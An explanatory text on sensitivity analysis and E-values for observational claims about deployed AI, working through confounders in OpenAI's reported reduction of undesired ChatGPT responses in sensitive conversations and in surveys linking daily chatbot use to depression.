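# Sensitivity analysis for observational claims about the behaviour and effects of deployed AI

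## Why usage data alone cannot settle what an AI system caused

Sensitivity analysis is a method for judging conclusions about cause and effect that rest on records instead of an experiment. The analyst takes a result, such as a higher rate of depression among heavy users of a chatbot, and works out how strong an unrecorded difference between heavy users and other people would have to be to produce that result if the chatbot had no effect. Epidemiologists first used the method in the 1950s, in the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Unrecorded differences between people now pose the same problem for claims about the effects of AI systems in public use.

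Companies that run AI systems hold usage data, including conversations, labels on those conversations, account activity and sometimes linked surveys. Companies and outside researchers use these data to conclude, for instance, that a new model gives fewer harmful responses or that heavy use makes people more depressed. Both are observational claims, which are conclusions about cause and effect drawn from data in which nobody assigned the supposed cause at random. The supposed cause (such as a model version, a feature or daily use) is called the exposure, and the supposed effect (such as an undesired response or a high depression score) is called the outcome.

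### Cause as a comparison

The claim that daily chatbot use made someone depressed means that the same person, over the same months, would not have become depressed without it. Nobody can observe both versions of those months. Analysts therefore compare daily users with people who seldom used the chatbot, and use the second group's outcomes to estimate what would have happened to the daily users otherwise.

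The substitution works only if the two groups would have had similar outcomes under the same conditions, and often they would not have. *Three controversies in health data science* uses the term confounding for this failure, in which the exposed people's outcomes would have differed from the unexposed group's even without the exposure. A confounder is a factor that contributes to such a difference because it affects the outcome and is more common in one group than in the other.

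Random assignment deals with confounders by making the exposure independent of everything else about a person. If a coin flip decides who gets the chatbot, people who are lonely, poor, sleepless or have a trait no one has thought of are as likely to land in one group as in the other. Some imbalance remains by chance, but it shrinks as the groups grow. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), the statistician Ronald Fisher explained that when A and B occur together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. If an experimenter has assigned A at random, the last two possibilities are ruled out, because the experimenter knows that "the fall of the dice" caused A. Without random assignment, all three remain possible. Chatbot use may cause depression, depression may lead people to use the chatbot, or loneliness may cause both.

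### Lonely users: a constructed example

Suppose a company surveys 10,000 users, half of whom use its chatbot daily and half occasionally. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect on depression. Lonely people have a 30% risk of depression and everyone else has a 10% risk, however much they use it. Lonely people tend to use the chatbot more, so they make up 60% of the daily users and 20% of the occasional ones.

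| Constructed data | Depressed among daily users | Depressed among occasional users | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Not lonely | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 1,100 of 5,000 (22%) | 700 of 5,000 (14%) | 1.57 |

The risk ratio is the probability of the outcome in the exposed group divided by the probability in the comparison group, so a value of 1 means no difference. Here the overall ratio is 22% divided by 14%, or 1.57. An analyst who saw only the bottom row might report that daily users are 57% more likely to be depressed, which is true as a description but wrong as a claim about the chatbot's effect.

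Many analyses report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of its not happening, so a 22% risk corresponds to odds of 0.22/0.78, or about 0.28. Dividing the daily users' odds by the occasional users' odds gives 1.73, compared with a risk ratio of 1.57. The two ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is rare. With risks of 2.2% and 1.4%, the risk ratio would still be 1.57 and the odds ratio would be 1.58. When the outcome is common, reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio exaggerates the difference.

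If the survey had included a question about loneliness, the company could compare daily users with occasional users separately among lonely people and among everyone else, and it would find a ratio of 1.00 in both groups. Statisticians call this adjustment, and matching and regression are ways of doing it with many factors at once. As Zhang and Small (2026) point out in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, adjustment balances only recorded causes, whereas randomisation in an experiment also balances unrecorded ones. Usage data can show behaviour in great detail, down to the second someone sent a message, but contain almost nothing about that person's marriage, health or job. Adjusting for age, country and subscription type removes the effect of loneliness only to the extent that loneliness is correlated with those three things.

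### What a million users would add

Usage data is attractive for its size, which solves the problem of chance differences between a sample and the population behind it. Analysts express the uncertainty from these differences with a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, would produce ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that this guarantee applies to the long run of intervals, not to any single one, and holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. Reading the interval as a range for a causal effect assumes, among other things, that the groups do not differ on any unrecorded confounder.

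In the constructed example, the true causal ratio is 1, but the estimate from 10,000 users is 1.57, and the standard formula gives an interval from 1.44 to 1.71. With the same percentages, the interval would run from 1.20 to 2.06 for 1,000 users and from 1.56 to 1.59 for a million. Because the comparison is confounded, adding users narrows the interval without moving the estimate closer to 1. *Some statistical memes which sound correct but aren't quite* describes the answer from a larger sample in such a comparison as "more precise but no less wrong". In a randomised trial, more participants do bring the estimate closer to the truth.

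Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, simulated the same problem. They generated data with ten candidate causes of one outcome. Two had sizeable effects, two had trivial ones and four had none. The remaining two also had no effect, but an unmeasured confounder linked them to the outcome. With 1,000 records, only the strongest real effects were consistently highly significant. With 1,000,000, the two confounded candidates looked nearly as significant as the real causes. Statistical significance is therefore weak evidence of causation in a dataset of millions of conversations, since almost any imbalance between the groups will produce it.

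### Three kinds of claim about deployed AI

The possible confounders of a claim depend on which groups the analyst compares. Most claims about deployed AI rest on one of three comparisons.

Claims about dependence, loneliness or depression usually compare heavier users with lighter ones. People choose how much to use a chatbot, and whatever leads them to use it more may also affect how they feel. The early stages of the outcome can themselves increase use. Someone becoming depressed, for example, may start talking to a chatbot at night months before a survey detects the depression. *Three controversies in health data science* describes a similar problem in a study of CT scans and later cancer. Some patients may have been scanned because of unexplained symptoms of a cancer that had not yet been diagnosed. The researchers excluded everyone diagnosed within a year of the scan, which reduces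 the problem but does not remove cancers that took longer to diagnose.

Other claims compare one model's users with another's, but different people, with different requests, end up with different models. If programmers mostly choose model A and people in distress mostly choose model B, then B will have more conversations that show emotional reliance even if the two models would answer every message identically. A company may also create such differences through its prices or by sending certain requests to certain models.

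A company's claim that a new model reduced harmful responses often rests on comparing the weeks before a release with the weeks after. An advantage of this comparison is that many of the users are the same people, with the same fixed traits, in both periods. But the difference could also come from something else that changed at the same time, such as a new routing rule, a revised safety filter, or an influx of new users curious about the launch. *Three controversies in health data science* describes a before-and-after study, covering 2007 to 2011, of a smoking policy. Care for newborn babies probably improved over the same years, and the design could not separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of the policy.

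### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's answer

A critic can object to any observational claim by saying that an unrecorded confounder might explain the result. If that objection were enough to dismiss a claim, nobody could learn about causes except by experiment. The first good answer to this problem came out of the dispute over smoking.

In an early study of smoking, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared about 1,500 lung cancer patients in British hospitals with a similar number of patients who had other conditions. They found more cigarette smokers, and more heavy ones, among the cancer patients. By 1958 Fisher had read that nineteen investigations agreed, but he remained unconvinced. He considered them "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind", and none had assigned smoking at random. Nobody could have run such an experiment, because it would have meant forbidding a thousand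 teenagers to smoke and compelling another thousand to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. Fisher thought it more likely that smoking and lung cancer had a common cause, and he proposed that some people's genes gave them both a taste for cigarettes and a susceptibility to the disease. He had some evidence that genes influence the taste for cigarettes. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) recounts his figures on twins, which showed distinctly different smoking habits in 51% of fraternal pairs but only 24% of identical pairs.

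Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959. They granted that such a factor might exist and asked how strong it would have to be to explain why smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. They showed that if smoking had no effect, the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

The reasoning is short. Suppose a share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers have the factor, that it raises the risk of cancer from $r_0$ to $r_1$, and that smoking has no effect. The risk ratio in the data will then be

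$$\frac{p_1 r_1 + (1-p_1)\,r_0}{p_0 r_1 + (1-p_0)\,r_0}.$$

This ratio is largest when $r_0$ is zero, so that only people with the factor ever get cancer, and it then equals $p_1/p_0$. Any cancer among people without the factor moves the ratio towards 1. To produce a ninefold risk, the factor must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which means that at most one non-smoker in nine can have it. The factor must also multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold, because the ratio would be only $r_1/r_0$ even if every smoker had the factor and no non-smoker did. Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, present these two requirements as the classical Cornfield conditions. They apply only to a single factor that a person either has or lacks. The E-value, their modern successor, does not have that restriction.

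Cornfield's group knew of no such factor and thought it very unlikely that anyone would find one. Fisher, according to Schield, never replied. Geneticists later found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher's common cause exists. But Zhang and Small point out that its effect is weak, since at a given level of smoking, the odds of lung cancer are only about 1.7 times as high for people with two copies of the variant as for people with none.

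The same test gives a different answer for the chatbot example, where the risk ratio is 1.57. Loneliness is three times as common among the daily users and triples the risk of depression. Both ratios are well above 1.57, and loneliness does account for the whole association. A trait only 1.4 times as common among daily users could not have done so, however much it raised the risk of depression.

### Fragile, robust and true

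A sensitivity analysis measures how fragile a conclusion is, but does not prove it. The smoking case can obscure this because the number was so large and the answer so clear. Cornfield's group did not rely on the number alone. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) notes that they could not refute every objection and that they argued from all the evidence together, including animal experiments and a risk that rose with the amount smoked. One critic suggested that the non-smokers in the studies were unusually healthy when they enrolled. If so, the gap between the groups should have narrowed over the years, but it widened.

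A claim with a low threshold may still be true. Zhang and Small discuss a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. On at least three days of the past week, 31% of them could not shake off the blues, compared with 10% of a matched group, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 6 to 41 percentage points. An unrecorded difference between the groups that accounted for 6 points would be enough to put the result in doubt. But the study included only crashes for which the driver was not responsible. Being hit by someone else is close to a matter of chance, so a hidden difference with even a 6-point effect seems unlikely.

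The opposite error is easier to make. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took large doses of vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The first group survived about 210 days on average and the second about 50. Zhang and Small calculated that hidden differences between the groups would have to account for at least 100 days of survival before the confidence interval included zero. Randomised trials later found that vitamin C did not improve survival. Cameron and Pauling had matched patients on age, sex and type of tumour but not on the stage of the disease, and there was evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier in their illness. A difference that large at the start could easily have accounted for 100 days of survival, even though 100 days sounds like a lot.

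## Stating the claim and listing what could confound it

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it had reduced "responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%" in conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI attributed most of the reduction to an update of ChatGPT's default model. Analysts need to restate this claim as a precise causal question before they can ask how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the result.

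### Six parts of a causal question

The question needs an exposure, a comparison, an outcome, a unit, a population and a period. One template with all six is "In this population, over this period, how much did the exposure change the outcome per unit, relative to the comparison?" OpenAI's headline suggests at least two questions of this form.

| Part | Did the model answer better? | Did users come to less harm? |
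|---|---|---|
| Exposure | GPT-5 Instant, version of 3 October 2025 | Access to ChatGPT with that version |
| Comparison | GPT-5 Instant, version of 15 August 2025 | Access to ChatGPT with the August version |
| Outcome | A response that breaks OpenAI's guidelines for sensitive conversations | Self-harm, a psychotic episode or a high depression score |
| Unit | One response | One person |
| Population | Responses in conversations that show distress or reliance | Everyone who used ChatGPT before the update, including people who later stopped |
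| Period | Some weeks before and after the update | Several months after the update |

The two versions come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which was published with the announcement and identifies GPT-5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model.

OpenAI's figures bear only on the first question. A suicidal user may ignore a well-worded suggestion to call a crisis line, and a user who gets a poor answer may come to no harm. As WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) pointed out, better answers do not show whether people in a crisis seek help sooner or change what they do. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* expressed hope that OpenAI would publish data within a year on whether the harms themselves had become rarer. When OpenAI described further progress in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive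 conversations* (2026), its figures again came from internal tests of responses.

The choice of unit affects how much weight each person gets. If one person in distress sends 300 messages and another sends three, the first has a hundred times the weight in a rate per message but the same weight in a rate per user. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but only 0.03% of messages do. As *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) sets out, treating each message as a separate case is also a problem because the reply a person receives depends on what that person has already typed, and so on traits that nobody recorded. Comparing people who received a comforting reply with people who received a blunt one therefore also means comparing different kinds of people.

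### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI estimated the rate of undesired responses in real ChatGPT traffic. It also had psychiatrists and psychologists rate responses to difficult conversations, and it ran an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Undesired responses in traffic, relative to GPT-5 of 15 August | Undesired responses in clinicians' ratings, relative to GPT-4o | Acceptable responses in the automated test, previous GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 |
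|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 39% fewer (n = 677) | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (n = 630) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (n = 507) | 50% → 97% |

The traffic figures correspond to risk ratios of 0.35 and 0.20, the form needed to calculate an E-value.

The clinicians' ratings avoid most of the confounding that could affect the traffic figures. When two models answer the same conversation, the user, the topic and the date are identical, so none of them can explain a difference between the answers. OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later built a forecasting method on this principle in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. The method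 shows how a model responds to a given situation, but it may miss what happens when users adapt to the new model over several exchanges. Ratings also depend on the raters, and the clinicians in OpenAI's study agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements.

The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, and OpenAI did not explain why. One practical difference is that a direct comparison can use any two models, whereas a traffic comparison works best between versions that had similar users. The update replaced the August version of GPT-5. By then, people who used GPT-4o had mostly chosen it deliberately.

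Because the baselines differ, the clinicians' 39% does not confirm or contradict the 65% from traffic. If both figures came from the same conversations, judged by the same standards, the August version of GPT-5 would have failed 0.61/0.35, or about 1.7, times as often as GPT-4o. For emotional reliance, the same calculation gives 0.58/0.20, or 2.9 times as often. That would be surprising, since users had complained that GPT-5 flattered them less than GPT-4o did. It is more likely that the two measurements covered different conversations or applied different standards, but the gap would also appear if something other than the model had helped to reduce the traffic figures.

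The automated test has a different weakness, which is that OpenAI built it around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model that was no better overall might score higher because it failed on different cases. Test scores can also differ from behaviour in real traffic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), a later model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm tests, but the company saw no increase in undesired responses about self-harm during online experiments.

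### The trial that would have answered the question

Epidemiologists look for gaps in a causal question by describing the randomised trial that would answer it, called the target trial. They then check how closely the observational data can imitate each part of that trial. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* lists the parts to specify, including who is eligible, what each group receives, how people enter the groups, which outcomes count and how long follow-up lasts. The exercise is useful even if some of the data do not exist, because it shows readers what is missing.

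For OpenAI's claim, the trial might have run as follows. On 3 October the company randomly assigns half of all accounts to keep the August model and gives the other half the update. Both halves have the same routing, crisis-line messages and parental controls. For four weeks, one fixed classifier finds the sensitive conversations and grades the responses, with no information about which model wrote them. The analysts keep everyone in their original group, including people who stop using ChatGPT.

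OpenAI's traffic comparison differs from this trial in several ways. The old and new versions served users in different weeks, and OpenAI described the later weeks only as "recent". It gave percentage reductions without the underlying rates, counts or confidence intervals, so readers cannot judge how much chance contributed. The mental health rate refers to challenging conversations, but OpenAI did not say whether the rates for self-harm and emotional reliance were shares of responses in sensitive conversations or of all responses. A share of all responses would fall if fewer distressed people used ChatGPT, even if the model stayed the same.

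The exposure also needs more precise wording. OpenAI attributed the improvement on self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The safeguards are part of the exposure if the question is about the whole package, but if it is about the model alone, they are simultaneous changes that could explain some or all of the result.

Companies can run trials like this one. About two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI reported on the same three areas in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), this time using A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions to randomly chosen users at the same time. The estimates had wide error bars because undesired responses were rare and the tests were fairly small. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor with high statistical confidence. The results for GPT-5.1 Instant were too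 uncertain to show whether it did better or worse than the October version of GPT-5 Instant.

### Compared with what?

In claims about people's wellbeing, the comparison is often the vaguest part. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot has no single effect, because the effect depends on what people would have done otherwise. In one experiment he describes, researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with GPT-3, an anonymous stranger online, YouTube or their own thoughts. Loneliness fell by roughly the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups and did not fall in the other two. The chatbot therefore reduced loneliness compared with YouTube but made little difference compared with a stranger.

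Other trials have been less favourable to chatbots. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), three weeks of daily chatbot use made no significant difference to loneliness compared with playing word games.

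Whether a chatbot reduces or increases loneliness on average can depend on what it replaces. Suppose that an hour with a chatbot leaves people 2 points less lonely than an hour alone, but 3 points lonelier than an hour with a friend. If 70% of chatbot hours replace time alone and 30% replace time with friends, the average effect is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 3 = −0.5 points, a small benefit. If the split is half and half, the same chatbot has an average effect of +0.5 points, a small harm.

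Usage data seldom show what people would otherwise have done with the time they spent on a chatbot. An analyst who compares heavy users with light ones is therefore comparing chatbot use with an unknown mix of seeing friends, watching television, sleeping and using other chatbots. Asking people in a survey what they would have done instead would help, although they may not know.

### A checklist of confounders for deployed AI

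Once the question is precise, an analyst can list what else might have produced the result. The table covers seven possibilities that are common with deployed AI. The directions it gives are for a claim that a new model reduced undesired responses. Some items are simultaneous changes or changes in measurement, which are not strictly confounders but can distort the comparison just as much.

| Possible explanation | Likely direction | Could the lab measure it? |
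|---|---|---|
| Users choose their model | Makes the model that distressed or attached users prefer look worse | Partly: it has their choices and earlier use, but not their reasons |
| Routing of sensitive conversations | Depends on which responses the analyst counts | Yes, from routing records |
| Changing user mix | Flatters the update if newcomers are mostly light users | Partly: it has account age and past use, but not health or loneliness |
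| News events | Either way | Partly: the dates are public, but their effect on who writes and why is harder to measure |
| Loss of dissatisfied users | Usually flatters the update | Partly: it can see who left, but not why or what happened to them |
| Simultaneous product changes | Usually flatters the update | Yes, if its record of changes is complete |
| Revised classifiers | Either way | Yes, by running one fixed classifier on both periods |

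**Users choosing their model.** Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, selects a model known for it and then rates its answers highly. Similar self-selection would affect any comparison of GPT-4o's traffic with another model's. According to Futurism, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after users complained. Users who went back to it were probably more attached to it than the average user, which would make GPT-4o look worse on emotional reliance. The problem is smaller for an update to the default model, because most users receive it without choosing it.

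**Routing.** On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some conversations showing acute distress to its slower "reasoning" models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). By 28 September, it had started testing a system that switched models message by message, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT quoted in Willison (2025). On 3 October, it announced the updated GPT-5 Instant together with a new routing rule, which sent sensitive conversations to that model if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*).

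If an analyst counts only GPT-5 Instant's responses, the update will look worse than it is, because the new routing rule sends that model difficult conversations from other models. If the analyst counts all of ChatGPT's responses, they will attribute any improvement from the routing to the update. Routing can move a lot of traffic. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive said the company's router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

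**Changing user mix.** ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and 800 million in October, according to WIRED, so at least one in eight of the October users was not among the August ones. A change in users could lower a model's failure rate without any change to the model. Suppose a model fails in 30% of severe conversations and 5% of mild ones. If severe conversations drop from 40% to 20% of the total, the overall failure rate drops from 15% to 10%, a reduction of a third. In this example, a 65% reduction would require severe conversations to drop from 40% to 1%.

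Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on the size of such effects. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment and from that of an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and compared how often it misbehaved in each set. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the largest error due to the difference in conversations was about 2.5-fold. A downward shift of that size would look like a 60% reduction. But this was the worst case and involved different models, so it is stronger evidence that the problem can be large than that it was large in October 2025.

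**News events.** In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI (Windows Central, *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*). Coverage of such a case may reduce the number of genuine crises in the data by leading distressed people to avoid the chatbot. It may also add invented crises by leading curious people and journalists to test it.

**Loss of dissatisfied users.** People who have a bad experience with a chatbot may stop using it, so those who remain are the ones it suits. Overlooking the same process has caused serious errors in medical research. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* reports that studies of hormone replacement therapy and statins disagreed with randomised trials largely because researchers had compared people already taking the drug with people who were not. People harmed early on had often stopped taking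 it, so they were no longer counted as users. To avoid this, analysts can define the groups on the day the exposure begins and follow everyone from then on, including those who leave.

**Simultaneous product changes.** *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, between the two versions in the comparison. Even the company can overlook a change. In early February 2026, OpenAI discovered that an adjustment on 10 January had accidentally shortened one model's thinking time at a particular setting. An analyst comparing January with December would have had no record of the change.

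**Revised classifiers.** If a new classifier flags more mild conversations as sensitive, the share of bad responses among flagged conversations falls, because mild conversations are easier to handle. OpenAI warned that its measurement tools change over time and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. It did not say whether it used the same classifier for August and October. An analysis of confounding does not address the errors of a classifier that stays the same.

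### Variables that the exposure affects

Adjusting for every variable in the data would be a mistake, because some of the differences between the groups are consequences of the exposure. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises analysts, as a general rule, not to adjust for anything determined after the exposure when estimating its effect.

Conversation length is an example. Suppose a new model encourages people to take breaks, so fewer conversations become long. Suppose also that long conversations produce more undesired responses with any model.

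| Constructed data | Undesired responses with the old model | Undesired responses with the new model | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | 50 of 500 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Short conversations | 10 of 500 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 1.00 |
| All conversations | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 0.60 |

If users were otherwise alike, the new model reduced undesired responses by 40%, entirely by keeping conversations short. An analyst who adjusts for length gets a ratio of 1.00 and concludes that the update did nothing. The numbers have the same pattern as the loneliness example in the previous section, where the adjusted ratio was the correct one. Loneliness came before chatbot use and affected it, whereas here the model affected conversation length. An analyst can't tell which situation applies from the tables alone and has to know the order of events.

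Adjustment of this kind can also create bias where there was none, as *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) explains. Suppose severe distress also makes conversations long. Under the new model, only the most distressed users keep talking for hours, while under the old one many others do too. Among long conversations, users of the new model would then be more distressed on average than users of the old one, and the update could appear harmful.

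The same difficulty may affect OpenAI's mental health figure, which is a rate among challenging conversations. If the updated model calms people early, some conversations never become challenging, and those that do are harder than before. The figure would then understate the improvement. Selecting conversations by the user's first message, before the model has replied, would avoid this.

Two recent studies of chat data follow the rule by using only earlier information. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) examines whether a chatbot's questions lead users to write more. The outcome is the user's next message, so the matching uses only what came before it, such as the model type, the topic and the user's earlier messages. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) compares people who use the same model version and describes them by their habits before that version's release.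 Both acknowledge that unrecorded differences between users may remain.

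## Computing an E-value

Cornfield's two conditions are separate minimums, and a factor that only just met both could not fully explain a ninefold risk of lung cancer. If the factor were nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiplied the risk by nine, it could produce a risk ratio of at most about 4.8. The E-value takes both ratios into account together.

### The bias factor

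Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a confounder by two ratios:

- $RR_{EU}$ measures how much more common the confounder is in one group than in the other. It is the share of exposed people who have the confounder divided by the share of unexposed people who have it.
- $RR_{UD}$ measures how strongly the confounder predicts the outcome. Among people with the same exposure, it is the risk for those who have the confounder divided by the risk for those who lack it.

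Both ratios describe what remains after adjustment. If an analyst has already adjusted for age, for example, they compare people of the same age. The bias factor is the most that a confounder with these two ratios can distort the risk ratio:

$$B = \frac{RR_{EU} \times RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU} + RR_{UD} - 1}$$

In the constructed example of lonely users, both ratios are 3, so the bias factor is 9/5, or 1.8.

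The formula follows from the one behind Cornfield's conditions, in which $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of exposed and unexposed people with the confounder. Dividing its numerator and denominator by the risk without the confounder gives a risk ratio of

$$\frac{1 + (RR_{UD}-1)\,p_1}{1 + (RR_{UD}-1)\,p_0}.$$

If $p_1$ is always $RR_{EU}$ times $p_0$, the ratio rises as the confounder becomes more common and peaks when every exposed person has it, so that $p_1$ is 1 and $p_0$ is $1/RR_{EU}$. Substituting those values gives $B$. Ding and VanderWeele proved that the same limit holds for confounders with any number of levels, several confounders acting together, and confounders that affect exposed and unexposed people differently.

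The bias factor is therefore an upper limit on the distortion, which is often smaller. Loneliness could have produced a risk ratio of 1.8, but it produced 1.57 because only 60% of the daily users were lonely. If 6% of daily users and 2% of occasional users had been lonely, both ratios would still be 3, but the risk ratio would be only 1.08. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) suggests avoiding the E-value when analysts know that the confounder is rare, because using it will make the result look far more fragile than it is.

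Analysts can easily get $RR_{EU}$ the wrong way round. It compares how common loneliness is among daily and occasional users, not how common daily use is among lonely people and others. In the example, 75% of lonely people and 33% of others used the chatbot daily, which gives a ratio of 2.25 and an odds ratio of 6. Both describe the same imbalance as the $RR_{EU}$ of 3, but the formula uses only $RR_{EU}$.

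For a confounder with many levels, such as a loneliness score, $RR_{EU}$ is the largest ratio at any level, and $RR_{UD}$ compares the levels with the highest and lowest risk. Extreme scores that almost nobody has can make both ratios enormous. VanderWeele and colleagues constructed a confounder with an infinite $RR_{EU}$ and an $RR_{UD}$ of 55.6. When they grouped its values into five levels, the ratios fell to 2.17 and 1.55, yet adjusting for the five levels would still have brought the estimate within 1% of the truth. It therefore makes more sense to compare broad groups, such as the loneliest and least lonely fifths of users, than the most extreme individuals.

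### From the bias factor to the E-value

An analyst with a particular confounder in mind can divide the observed risk ratio by $B$ to find the smallest risk ratio that could remain after adjusting for it. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, do this for a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed infants to die of a respiratory infection (95% interval 1.8 to 8.7). The study had no data on smoking. Suppose smoking was twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed and quadrupled the infants' risk. The bias factor would be 8/5, or 1.6, and the risk ratio would still be at least 2.4, with a lower 95% limit of 1.1.

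One objection to this kind of calculation is that researchers can choose ratios that make their own results look robust. The E-value removes the choice by asking how large the two ratios would have to be if they were equal. Call that common value $E$ and set the bias factor equal to the observed risk ratio, $RR$:

$$RR = \frac{E^2}{2E - 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E^2 - 2\,RR\,E + RR = 0.$$

This quadratic equation has two solutions, but one is never above 1. The other is the E-value:

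$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

For the lonely users, the E-value is 1.57 + √(1.57 × 0.57), or 2.52. A confounder whose ratios are both below 2.52 cannot explain the whole association. Loneliness can, because both of its ratios are 3.

A confounder can have one ratio below the E-value if the other is high enough to compensate. These pairs are each just sufficient to explain the risk ratio of 1.57:

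| How much more common among daily users ($RR_{EU}$) | How much it must multiply the risk ($RR_{UD}$) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.67 |
| 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 1.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.57 |

The last row is Cornfield's condition for the effect on risk.

The E-value is always larger than the risk ratio, which can make a weak association look strong. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives an E-value of 1.43 for a risk ratio of 1.1, which is a 10% difference in risk, and an E-value of 3.41 for a risk ratio of 2.

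**Ratios below 1.** If the exposure appears to reduce the outcome, the analyst first divides 1 by the risk ratio. In VanderWeele and Ding's example, the risk ratio for breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia is 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91). Since 1/0.80 is 1.25, the E-value is 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25), or 1.8.

VanderWeele and Ding recommend also computing an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. This second E-value measures how much confounding would make the data compatible with no effect, allowing for chance. For leukaemia, that end of the interval is 0.91, so the E-value is 1.4. If the interval already includes 1, the second E-value is 1, because no confounding is needed.

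More data can raise the second E-value, but only up to the first, which is 2.52 in the lonely-users example. The second would be about 1.7 with 1,000 users, 2.2 with 10,000 and 2.49 with a million. A p-value can get arbitrarily close to zero if the sample is large enough, so the two measures can rank results differently. The leukaemia result had a p-value below 0.001. A study of breastfeeding and ovarian cancer had a higher p-value, 0.006, but its E-values were 3.4 and 1.8. The evidence of an association was better for leukaemia, but the association with ovarian cancer would be harder to explain by confounding.

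*Website and R Package for Computing E-Values* (Mathur, Ding and colleagues, 2018) presents free tools for these calculations. VanderWeele and Ding want every observational study of causes to report E-values or some other sensitivity analysis, although statisticians disagree about how much E-values help.

### Daily AI use and depressive symptoms

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed an internet survey of 20,847 adults from all 50 states, conducted in April and May 2025. Participants reported how often they used AI and completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms over the past two weeks on a scale from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. About 10% of participants used AI daily.

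Daily AI use was associated with higher odds of at least moderate symptoms (odds ratio 1.29, 1.15 to 1.46). Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a rural, suburban or urban area. Adding social media use to their models of symptom scores made little difference. They had no data on earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which they named as a possible confounder. Because the survey measured AI use and symptoms at the same time, they could not tell which came first.

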